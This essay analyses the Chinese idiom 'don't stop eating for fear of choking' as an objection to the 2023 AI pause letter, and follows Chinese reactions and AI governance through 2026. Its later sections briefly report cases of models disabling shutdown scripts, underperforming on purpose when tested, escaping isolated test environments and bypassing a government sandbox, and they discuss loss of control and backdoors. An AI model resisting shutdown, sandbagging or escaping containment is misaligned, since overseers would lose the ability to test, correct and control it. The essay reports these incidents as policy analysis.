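# "Don't stop eating for fear of choking" (因噎废食): Chinese objections to pausing AI

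## What the idiom says and how it works as an argument against a pause

因噎废食 (yīn yē fèi shí) is a Chinese idiom that means "to stop eating for fear of choking". People use it to mock anyone who gives up something necessary because it carries a risk. Since the spring of 2023, it has also stood for a common Chinese objection to halting AI. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American and European think tank, called on AI laboratories to stop training their strongest models for at least six months. Critics in China replied, some using the idiom and some in other words, that a country should govern AI while developing it rather than stop.

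In everyday Chinese, the idiom is used to criticize overreaction. Hanbook's entry *yīn yē fèi shí* marks it as derogatory and translates it as "refrain from doing something necessary for fear of a slight risk". Its examples are closing an airport because one airline has problems and abandoning reform because a new undertaking will involve mistakes. Several dictionaries give "to cut off one's nose to spite one's face" as the English equivalent, but the Taipei Times' *Chinese practice* (2018) rightly calls the match inexact, because the Chinese idiom is about fear, not spite. "Throwing the baby out with the bathwater" is a closer match.

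Another dictionary example, from Jyut Dictionary, applies the idiom to a contested subject: abolishing the death penalty because courts may convict the wrong person would be to stop eating for fear of choking. An abolitionist would reply that a state can do without executions, and that the risk of killing an innocent person is not slight. "Necessary" and "slight" are both part of the idiom's definition, so anyone who applies it to a case has already assumed the two things that the other side denies.

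### An old argument against disarmament

The idiom goes back to a passage about weapons. In the third century BC Lü Buwei, chief minister of the state of Qin, sponsored a team of scholars who compiled the *Lü Shi Chun Qiu*, known in English as *The Annals of Lü Buwei*. In the chapter 荡兵 (Dang Bing) they made three comparisons in a row. Some people have choked to death, and it would be perverse to ban food everywhere on that account. Others have died in boats, and a ban on boats would be just as perverse. Some rulers have lost their states by going to war, and it is no less perverse to want the whole world to lay down its arms. (The character for "choking" in the old text can also mean spoiled food, and the philosopher Chris Fraser, in *The Mozi and Just War Theory in Pre-Han Thought*, reads it as food poisoning. The argument runs the same way.)

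The earliest version was itself an argument against disarmament. Fraser explains that its targets were thinkers who wanted states to renounce arms entirely. The *Annals* replies that fighting is as old as human life, that political authority grew out of it, and that rulers can no more give up punitive war than parents can give up discipline. It compares arms to water and fire, which people cannot do without and which do good or harm depending on the user's skill.

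This was a reply to people who wanted total and permanent abolition. The Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mozi, held a more moderate view at the time. They condemned wars of aggression but accepted wars of defence, and were experts in fortification. They also allowed punitive war, but under conditions so strict that hardly any real war could have met them. The chapters of the *Annals* that follow Dang Bing attack the idea that only defence is ever right, which Fraser points out wasn't quite the Mohists' position either. The food comparison is a good argument against someone who wants no weapons at all, but a weak one against someone who wants strict limits on their use.

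About a thousand years later, Lu Zhi, an official of the Tang dynasty, gave the phrase nearly its present wording. The emperor Dezong had grown reluctant to consult his officials because he felt they had abused his openness. In a memorial of 783, Lu Zhi reminded him of people who gave up food because of choking and of others who drowned themselves for fear of drowning, and urged him not to let a small worry block a great principle. The idiom is at its most persuasive here, because an emperor cannot rule without advice, can usually survive bad advice, and can tell good advice from bad if he listens carefully. Later writers kept using the phrase about affairs of state. Chinese Notes' entry *因噎废食* lists it in two chapters of ministers' biographies in the official *History of Ming*.

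### What the 2023 letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The institute asked all AI labs to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

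The letter also included a plan for the pause. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and tracking large pools of computing power. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported more than 30,000 signatories. When it was published that September, the six months had run out and no leading lab had paused.

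The letter states that its proposal "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". Staff at the Future of Life Institute had drafted it in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the letter did not call for a ban on all research or on systems already on the market. The request concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train anything larger than GPT-4. The FAQs suggested a workable threshold based on the total computation used in a training run, which most researchers then considered a fair proxy for a model's power.

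### The objection, premise by premise

Spelled out as an argument, the idiom's use against the letter looks something like this:

1. AI is necessary, as food is.
2. Serious harm from it is uncommon, and care makes it less common still.
3. Stopping would cost more than the risk it removes.
4. Therefore, govern AI and carry on developing it.

The conclusion more or less follows from the premises. None of the premises is unreasonable, but each is much easier to defend as an objection to a total and lasting ban on AI than as an objection to the letter.

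A person who stops eating altogether dies. The letter proposed only a six-month delay in training models stronger than GPT-4, and during that time the world would still have had GPT-4, every other system on the market, and all the researchers working to improve them. Even so, a delay can do harm. If a later model would help to find a drug, people who need that drug wait longer, and some of them die before it arrives.

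The necessity claim is stronger when AI is compared to the weapons in the old text rather than to the food. A country may need advanced AI because other countries have it. A state's need for arms, unlike a person's need for food, depends a great deal on what its neighbours have. This is a serious reason not to pause alone, but a much weaker reason to reject the joint pause the letter called for, because a need that comes from rivalry shrinks when the rivals stop too.

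The two sides disagree most about the premise about care. People know roughly how often diners choke, and they know to chew, slow down and learn first aid. Choking also kills one person at a time, so everyone else can learn to eat more carefully. Many of AI's harms are similar, and the idiom is right about those. The institute's own list in the FAQ includes discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers, and it is reasonable to think that rules and better engineering can reduce all of these while development continues. A halt to training would do little about them anyway, since they come largely from systems already in use, which the letter did not ask to stop.

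The idiom is much less convincing about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. There is no record of past cases from which to estimate how rare this is. It is also unclear what precaution would correspond to chewing, since the letter objected that nobody, including the developers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" these systems. And the harm might be irreversible and fall on everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk. The *Annals* passage fits this risk better than the food comparison because a ruler who loses a state does not get it back, although other states survived to learn from the defeat.

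Opponents of a pause can fairly reply that engineers learn to be careful by building and testing advanced systems and seeing how they fail, so a lab that stops building may stop learning. The letter partly addressed this by asking developers to use the pause to make existing models more interpretable and robust. In 2023 it was unclear whether work on GPT-4 would teach anyone enough about its successors, and the idiom doesn't help answer that question.

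The harm from a pause depends on how long it lasts, and the letter set a minimum of six months but no maximum. Its FAQ conceded that the governance work it called for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and no lab in 2023 had an obvious way to meet the standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt. The precedents the letter mentions are human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics, which are mostly things that societies have tried to shut down or restrict permanently. A reader could reasonably suspect that the pause would turn into a ban.

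The FAQ cites a better precedent. In the 1970s scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, because they feared the hazards. At the Asilomar conference of 1975 they prohibited certain experiments and agreed on rules for the rest. Research resumed, and biotechnology flourished. Fear clearly did not make the scientists abandon the research, which is the mistake the idiom describes. It was an easier case than AI, though, because the scientists were a fairly small community and weren't in a commercial race worth billions of dollars.

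### How much risk a pause has to remove

The objectors' best argument, which doesn't depend on AI being safe, is that a pause removes little risk if rivals ignore it. If one group of developers stops and another doesn't, the dangerous model still gets built, perhaps a few months later and perhaps by people who take less care. The group that stopped bears the full burden of the pause and gains almost nothing from it.

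The Future of Life Institute had anticipated this, so the letter called for a verifiable pause that included all key actors. But it gave no method of verification. The closest thing to one, tracking large pools of computing power, was something developers and policymakers were to build alongside the pause. The letter's fallback was a government moratorium, but a government can impose one only on its own country's companies, and the letter did not propose a treaty. The Future of Life Institute also argued in the FAQ that six months is too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing a system that nobody can control. The point about catching up is plausible and suggests that a short pause would carry little competitive risk, but it doesn't show that the pause would be effective.

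The two sides would have to settle whether a pause would reduce the expected harm from an AI catastrophe by more than the loss from delayed benefits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the delay would lose 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. The reduction in expected harm is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe multiplied by 1,000, so the pause would be worthwhile only if it lowered that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points.

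Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk, not on how large the risk is. People who argue about whether AI is really dangerous often overlook this. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should still reject the pause if six months would not lower that figure. But even a person who puts it at only 0.5% should accept a pause that would halve it, since a reduction of a quarter of a percentage point is well over the threshold.

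The same calculation can include rivals. Suppose a pause by every leading developer would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, for a gain of 3 units and a loss of 1. If developers who account for four fifths of the risk carried on, and the benefit shrank in proportion, the pause would lower the chance by only 0.06 points. That is worth 0.6 units, less than the developers who stopped would lose by pausing. If the lead passed to more reckless developers, the chance of catastrophe might even rise. Someone who fears catastrophe can therefore consistently support a joint pause and oppose one that rivals don't join.

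The inputs are also open to dispute. If delay does 20 units of harm, because AI would have cured diseases or made poor countries richer, the threshold rises to 2 percentage points. If the catastrophe is human extinction and its harm is a million units, the threshold falls to 0.0001 points, and almost any pause with a remote chance of helping looks worthwhile. That last result should make advocates of a pause a little uncomfortable, because with a large enough imagined disaster, the same calculation would justify giving up nearly anything, which is the habit of mind the idiom mocks. To avoid this problem, advocates need evidence that a particular pause, with particular participants, would actually lower the chance of disaster. An objector who wants to show that it wouldn't lower that chance needs the same kind of evidence, about how much harm delay does and what rivals would do, and the idiom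 doesn't provide it.

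## How China reacted to the 2023 pause letter

Opinion in China split over the letter. Executives at several leading technology companies rejected a pause almost immediately. The following week a state newspaper published an opinion piece in favour of one, and some Chinese researchers signed the letter. In a survey of 566 people, supporters and opponents were about equal in number. Most critics made the same point as the idiom, but there is no verified case of a Chinese official, scholar or executive using 因噎废食 itself against the letter that spring.

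### The companies' refusal

The letter became a big story in China on 29 March 2023. That day, the Chinese technology publication Founder Park ran *千人联名叫停 AI 研究？* (2023) ("A thousand people sign a call to halt AI research?"), which dismissed the proposal as naive and unrealistic. Much of the article concerns the signatures. Founder Park tested the form with an invented name and noted that a widely shared screenshot listed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a signatory, although his name was no longer on the site. Elon Musk, who did sign, was planning his own AI laboratory and stood to gain if OpenAI stopped. These are fair complaints about a petition, but they have little bearing on whether a pause was a good idea.

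The article also reports a better argument, which Altman had made in a recent interview. He thought developers should keep improving their systems and learn early, so that they never face a problem they have only one chance to get right. This is a good reason to build in small steps, but it doesn't establish how large the next step can safely be, which is what the letter was about.

On 30 March several executives gave their views at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference of politicians and business leaders. China Daily (2023) reported that Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, did not want GPT-4 technology to stop or slow down, saying "once tech advances, there is no way to stop or reverse it". Du called the technology a double-edged sword and wanted more work on making it safe and controllable. Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of the search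 company Baidu, which had just launched a competitor to ChatGPT, urged Chinese companies to act quickly instead of thinking too much. The economist Justin Yifu Lin of Peking University told people to embrace technological change instead of worrying about it.

Du's remark contains two objections. The first, which is the idiom's argument, is that people should use a risky technology carefully. The second is that nobody can stop it anyway. If the second were true, there would be no need to argue against stopping. It also isn't obviously true of a six-month delay in a few very expensive training runs, which is much easier to arrange than getting the whole world to abandon an invention.

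The most quoted critic was Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology, who posted a response on the social media platform Weibo the same day. He expected GPT to start a new industrial revolution and make any country that had it more productive and competitive, so he thought China had to catch up. According to Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’* (2023), he added that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". He also thought Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early for them to worry about the risks.

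The rest of the post makes that last claim rather puzzling. *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, by Ben Jiang in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported Zhou's prediction that GPT-6 to GPT-8 would develop consciousness and even evolve into a new species. Zhou also wrote that "no one has a definitive answer" on how humans should handle the security challenges. Someone who believes all this has a strong reason to worry early. The most charitable reading is that Zhou thought Chinese companies didn't yet need to worry about their own models. But then the proposed pause wouldn't have affected them, because by Zhou's own estimate no Chinese company would reach the letter's threshold for about two years.

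Zhou is also the person most likely to have used the idiom, but the English reports translate him too freely to show whether he did. *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu, 2023) has him calling a failure to develop the models the biggest risk to security, while China Daily's other report has him saying it "poses the greatest insecurity". In both versions, Zhou goes further than the idiom by treating stopping as the main danger and not just an overreaction.

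Scholars who opposed the letter also made this point without using the idiom. Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told the Global Times that technological progress should not stop. The same article quotes the science minister, Wang Zhigang, on promoting development while taking account of technology's good and bad sides, but he said this on 24 February, a month before the letter. These early reactions include no direct response to the letter from an official.

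### The Chinese case for pausing

On 3 April, the English-language state newspaper China Daily took the opposite side from the executives. Its short opinion piece *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) warns of irreversible risks and describes a halt to training giant systems as "the only way for humanity to prevent high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable". The caption of the accompanying photograph is about Chinese companies not wanting a pause.

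"The only way" is much too strong, and the piece offers no argument for it. Although an opinion piece isn't government policy, its appearance in a state newspaper shows that supporting a pause was an acceptable position in China at the time. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, explains that Chinese experts tend not to contradict the Communist Party's guidelines in public, but are quite free to comment where the leadership has not yet taken a view.

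South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* describes signatories from the mainland and Hong Kong who had quite different reasons for supporting the pause letter. One, named Cai, thought AI was advancing too fast, leaving people only a couple of years to prepare, and that nobody could simply pray for a stronger AI to have compassion for humans. Another, Zhang, disagreed with parts of the letter but hoped for a better way to coordinate the big companies' work on language models. Zhang also expected the models to put many people out of work.

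The University of Hong Kong was asking students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a policy on assessment and homework. "We're not banning this forever," Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering there, told the newspaper. The university wanted its students to learn about AI and needed some time to adjust, so it would have been unfair to accuse it of giving up food for fear of choking. But this was an easier case than a pause in AI development. A university can set rules for its own students and knows roughly what it has to decide by the end of the semester, while AI companies had no common authority over them and no agreed test for when to resume.

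Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading state-backed laboratory, also signed the letter. Yet in a 2025 interview he argued that nobody should blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, and that the answer is to build stronger shields. This is very close to the idiom's argument, but Logogram points out that Huang gave no sign of having changed his mind about the pause. The two views are compatible if a pause is for building shields. Logogram also comments that a six-month pause would interrupt the sharpening of the spear rather than blunt it.

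### A survey of 566 people

The best evidence beyond individual quotations is a survey by two research centres under Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One is the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (CAIEG), and the other is the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI). *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* reports the results of the anonymous online questionnaire, which 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered by 4 April 2023. The headcounts below are calculated from the published percentages.

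| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training above GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all large-model research for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not accounted for | 6.88% | 39 |

Together, the two kinds of pause had 33.04% in favour, slightly more than the 30.57% against. The difference is 14 people, too few to be meaningful even in a random sample of this size. It would also be misleading to add the sceptics to the opponents and report that 60% rejected a pause, since a person who expects a pause to fail may still want one that works.

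In the survey, the written comments from opponents and sceptics come closest to the idiom. Some thought the benefits of large models outweighed the drawbacks. Others wanted to respond actively to the challenges but wrote that this "does not mean we should stop developing", which is the point of the idiom. Some considered a real stop impossible and the letter "just a show", much as Founder Park had called it performance art. Others thought large models were overrated, so there was little to fear. This last objection conflicts with the idiom, which implies that AI is as necessary as food.

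Supporters of a pause worried about opaque models, loss of control, misuse, unemployment and threats to human existence. They also thought AI was developing too fast for regulators, who did not yet have effective methods. Most of them still expected continued work on large models to benefit society. Of all respondents, 86.04% expected this, so even if the other 13.96% all supported a pause, they made up less than half of its supporters.

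Respondents agreed far more about rules. Of all respondents, 90.81% said every large model used in social services should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework, as did 143 of the 173 who opposed the pause (82.66%). CLAI and CAIEG conclude that these opponents saw such frameworks as the key to the problem.

The result is good evidence that opponents of a pause were not against regulation, but it doesn't show whether they would have accepted rules strict enough to delay a powerful model. The question didn't specify what a framework would require, and it is easy to support safety rules with no stated drawbacks. It also covered models in use, while the letter concerned the training of new ones. Someone could consistently support both strict rules for services and a pause in training, and the letter called for both.

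The respondents hardly represented the country, since they chose to take part, 92.05% already knew about giant AI models, and 85.16% had used products based on them. Zeng, the lead author, had signed the letter, which is a reason for caution, although the nearly even result doesn't suggest an attempt to manufacture support.

The write-up also contains errors. It attributes the opinion that large models are dangerous as tools of competition between nations to 0.15% of participants, which is less than one person. It also describes 45.71% first as the share of the pause's opponents who worked on large models, and then as the share of people working on large models who opposed the pause. The second description is more likely to be correct, because no whole number of people out of the 173 opponents comes to 45.71%, whereas 32 out of 70, for example, does. If so, people who worked on large models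 were considerably more likely to oppose a pause than respondents in general, but more than half of them did not oppose it.

### Zeng Yi's answer to the objection

Zeng gave his own reasons in a 12 May interview in Wenhui Daily, a Shanghai newspaper. In *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi"), Shen Qiusha (2023) asked him why a six-month pause was necessary. Zeng replied that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He said companies were all rushing to build large models, and few of them talked about how to prevent harm. He argued that people were experimenting too early and too aggressively with something they had not prepared for, so they should first stop, think and deal with some of the risks.

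Zeng did not expect a six-month pause to be enough, but he thought it was worth trying and certainly better than making no preparations. He wanted each advance in the technology to come with an advance in safety and ethics, and he compared governance to a compulsory exam question.

The idiom assumes that AI can be developed with care, and Zeng replied directly that companies were moving ahead before they had learned how to do so safely. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, since he regarded the models of 2023 as information-processing tools that only seemed intelligent and had no real understanding. His examples were false information, loss of trust and people handing responsibility to machines, and they weaken his case because a halt to training would not have addressed most of these problems. His argument is stronger for future models, whose risks nobody had yet been able to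 study.

Shen Qiusha also interviewed Liang Zheng, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who made perhaps the best case for carrying on. Liang described the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators can't foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and by the time they can see them, it is often too late or too expensive to act. People had overcome this problem many times by adjusting the rules as they went. They put brakes on cars before selling them widely, then spent about a century adding inspections, certification and airbags. Liang wanted AI rules to work similarly, with strict controls in high-risk fields and little more than labelling in ordinary office use.

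Cars are a better comparison than food because they were new and dangerous, and people made them safer without banning them, though this took decades and a great many crashes. Liang conceded that AI seemed different because it was moving too fast, which was Zeng's main point. Liang was still optimistic because governments had responded promptly, and China had published draft rules for generative AI within five months of ChatGPT's release. The history of cars doesn't show whether prompt rules for today's services would help with much stronger models later.

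### Would a pause have helped China?

Some critics in the United States opposed the letter because of China. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023) carries a warning from the Center for Data Innovation, a group backed by Cisco, eBay and Google, against "hitting pause on the technology, and allowing China to gain an advantage". In *Halting AI*, published by the Indian outlet Firstpost, Das (2023) noted that several Chinese scientists supported the letter and suggested that Musk and China both had ulterior motives.

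The allegation does not fit the Chinese reaction well. If a pause was a gift to China, the companies with the most to gain should have welcomed it, but iFlytek's representative at Boao wanted GPT-4 technology to keep advancing, and Zhou wanted China to develop its own models regardless. Zhou did think a moratorium would not hinder China, which is part of what the American critics feared. But he gave this as a reason for Chinese companies to ignore the letter, and nothing in the reports of his post shows him welcoming the chance to catch up.

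The American worry does have some basis, however. If Zhou's estimate was right, none of the few companies that the letter would have stopped at first was Chinese. Chinese companies could have kept working towards GPT-4's level without breaking the letter's terms. A six-month pause would have cut their lag from two years to about eighteen months, a real gain that would still have left them well behind.

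Zeng thought six months was too short. During a two-year pause, Chinese companies might have caught up, and the letter's terms would then have applied to them too. The pause would have depended on whether they also stopped, and nothing their executives said in the spring of 2023 suggested that they would.

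## What China does instead of pausing

China's official policy on AI is 发展和安全并重, "equal weight on development and security". The state promotes the technology and controls its risks at the same time, so in theory it doesn't have to sacrifice either goal. So far the policy has produced binding rules for AI services offered to the public and a long, non-binding list of more advanced risks, but little that would stop a company from training a stronger model.

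Because 安全 means both "safety" and "security", a censor, a military planner and a scientist worried about loss of control can all support the formula with different dangers in mind. It also doesn't settle what should happen when the two goals conflict. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, suggests that innovation would take precedence. The committee commits itself to giving the two goals equal weight, but in the same sentence calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". It describes preventing risks as the starting point and the aim of governance.

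*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes a blunter version that it describes as a common turn of phrase in the Communist Party: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The quote is the title of an analysis by the AI scholar Zhang Linghan. Zhou Hongyi was therefore repeating a familiar Party line when he said nearly the same thing about the pause letter. Taken literally, the phrase is incompatible with giving development and security equal weight, because a pause would be a security failure whatever risks it removed.

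### The rules of 2023

In April 2023, within weeks of the pause letter, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required developers to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all their training data and outputs, which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. TC260 has since conceded in Framework 3.0 that a model can't be absolutely reliable if it makes decisions statistically. Enforcing the draft as written might have halted public chatbots in China.

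Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles suggesting specific changes to the draft rules, and technology companies, Baidu in particular, quietly lobbied for changes too. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came out in July and adopted many of the suggestions. The measures require developers to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of their training data, rather than guarantee it. They also exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

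The draft rules required a security assessment before any public release. The final rules require an assessment and registration of the algorithm only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which still includes the major chatbots. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, according to Singer and Sheehan.

The compulsory check before release does restrain companies, and critics who think China simply lets them race ahead tend to overlook it. But the check mainly concerns what a chatbot tells its users. Singer and Sheehan report that the CAC's specialised teams concentrated on whether models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately. A model could easily pass that test and still be good at designing pathogens or deceiving its developers.

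A company also applies to release a model only after training it, and by then it may have been using the model internally for months. This is a serious gap if the danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human work, because a company could do that without releasing anything to the public.

Regulators later followed the same pattern with their rules on AI companions, issuing a strict draft and then a softer final text. As AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains, they dropped requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale, but strengthened the protection of children and banned virtual partners and family members for minors. Consultation in China can therefore strengthen rules as well as weaken them. Regulators seem willing to give up what companies can't do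 while insisting on what they consider most important, which in neither case was the risk of losing control of a powerful model.

### Framework 3.0

That risk has a much larger place in the non-binding documents. TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. It had prepared the text under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement on the state news agency Xinhua's website, records. It sorts the risks by where they come from:

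| Class of risk | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities | False outputs, poisoned training data, models that evade safeguards |
| Application | Mistaken or malicious use | Agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
| Derivative | Wider effects on society | Damage to social structures, the environment and ethics; AI escaping human control |

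The preface goes further than one might expect from a standards committee, saying that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement. It also raises the possibility that the technology will develop beyond people's ability to foresee and control it. A separate box lists incidents from industry reports in which models disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of isolated test environments into real systems.

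This concern has grown with each edition. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces it to the first framework of 2024, in which TC260 could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) called that edition a standards roadmap and saw growing concern in it about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

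Framework 3.0's list of security risks also includes the export controls that "individual countries" use to cut off chips and software. For an American advocate of a pause, restricting chips is one of the few ways to enforce it. TC260 lists these restrictions alongside poisoned data and models that resist shutdown, which makes it harder to imagine China accepting a pause that depended on foreign control of its chip supply.

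TC260 wants regulators to grade each risk by the setting in which the AI is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, and to match the safeguards to the grade. Regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try out new products under supervision, are meant to leave room for mistakes. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies on how the testing should work. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks, with testing continuing throughout. Li describes governance that runs alongside the technology, so development would not have to pause.

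Regulating AI while it develops only works if the regulator can keep up. In the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the CAC's technical centres, admits that China still lacks routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. These tests are fairly basic compared with checking whether a model is hiding its abilities.

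The framework is not binding, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies, says Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). That possible use gives the framework some force in a country where, as Singer and Sheehan note, AI companies increasingly try to anticipate what the central government wants. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly describes the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding law. Still, a company that ignored the advice on developing models would not be breaking any rule.

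The CAC and other bodies issued more specific guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. In the idiom's terms, these measures amount to chewing carefully. They are probably enough for an agent that makes an ordinary mistake, such as booking the wrong flight, but they help less with an agent that conceals what it is doing.

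### Is there a stop button?

China's leaders talk about control more readily than about stopping. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI favours an international halt to advanced AI and chose statements that encourage it, but Reuters also reported Xi saying that AI should "always remain under human control". That month Xi compared AI to a fast horse that must also run steadily, which leaves room for slowing AI down without abandoning it. Two months later, though, the Foreign Ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026).

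Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer to the pause letter's reasoning at Davos in January 2025, when he warned against unrestrained competition in AI. If competition makes AI dangerous, the natural remedy is for the competitors to agree on limits. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, said that people must be able to press the stop button. His statement is consistent with the idiom, because wanting to be able to stop AI is different from proposing to stop it. But his principle doesn't settle who would decide to stop it or on what grounds.

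In an essay, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a law that would let the State Council, China's central government, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. The power would be subject to strict criteria to prevent abuse. Zhou cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, summarised the essay in late 2025.

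This proposal is the most direct Chinese answer to the idiom from within the policy world, because it treats the power to stop as part of responsible development, but it is still only a proposal. Zhou Hui would add the power after China had passed a comprehensive AI law, and acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs one yet. The State Council announced plans for such a law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. In August 2026 a senior Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into AI legislation, a step that comes before a bill.

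The existing rules do give regulators a weaker power to halt AI. Under the 2023 Interim Measures, they can order a company to suspend a generative AI service if the company commits a serious breach or refuses to correct one. The measures govern services rather than the training of models as such, though they also set standards for the training data behind those services. A regulator could use them to take a dangerous chatbot offline, but they set no threshold of computing power or capability above which a company must stop training.

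The Chinese state could, however, halt a training run without a new law. Singer and Sheehan recall that it suspended the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, and wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. Provincial authorities now reportedly screen investors before they can meet the leaders of DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI start-up, and some of its staff have reportedly handed in their passports. A government with this much power over its companies could stop a few laboratories quite quickly, but it hasn't published a test for when it should.

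In November 2025 Zeng Yi, who signed the 2023 letter, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Their group of about 40 experts proposed international emergency protocols that would include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models once someone identifies a catastrophic risk. AI Safety in China found little sign that the idea had reached senior leaders, because official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. TC260 had issued guidelines for AI emergencies that September, but AI Safety in China notes that they don't explicitly address frontier risks.

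### What the laboratories do

One reason for the lack of urgency is that an influential state think tank doesn't expect loss of control soon. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) proposed ranking risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. It rated data leaks from chatbots as medium priority and loss of control over human-level AI as medium to low, because it considered loss of control extremely severe but unlikely in the near term.

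This is a more careful version of the idiom's premise that the risk is slight, but a low probability is not very reassuring when the harm would be extreme. Including technological maturity also gives a danger lower priority until the technology exists, which is reasonable for data leaks but not for irreversible harm. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and preparation. But ten months later TC260 was listing real cases of models resisting shutdown and escaping isolation, and in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a British government testing sandbox. People contained these incidents, so they don't prove that a catastrophe is close, but they make "unlikely in the near term" harder to take for granted.

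CAICT has found present dangers in the AI models it has tested. It rated nine of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT invites companies to register for such assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

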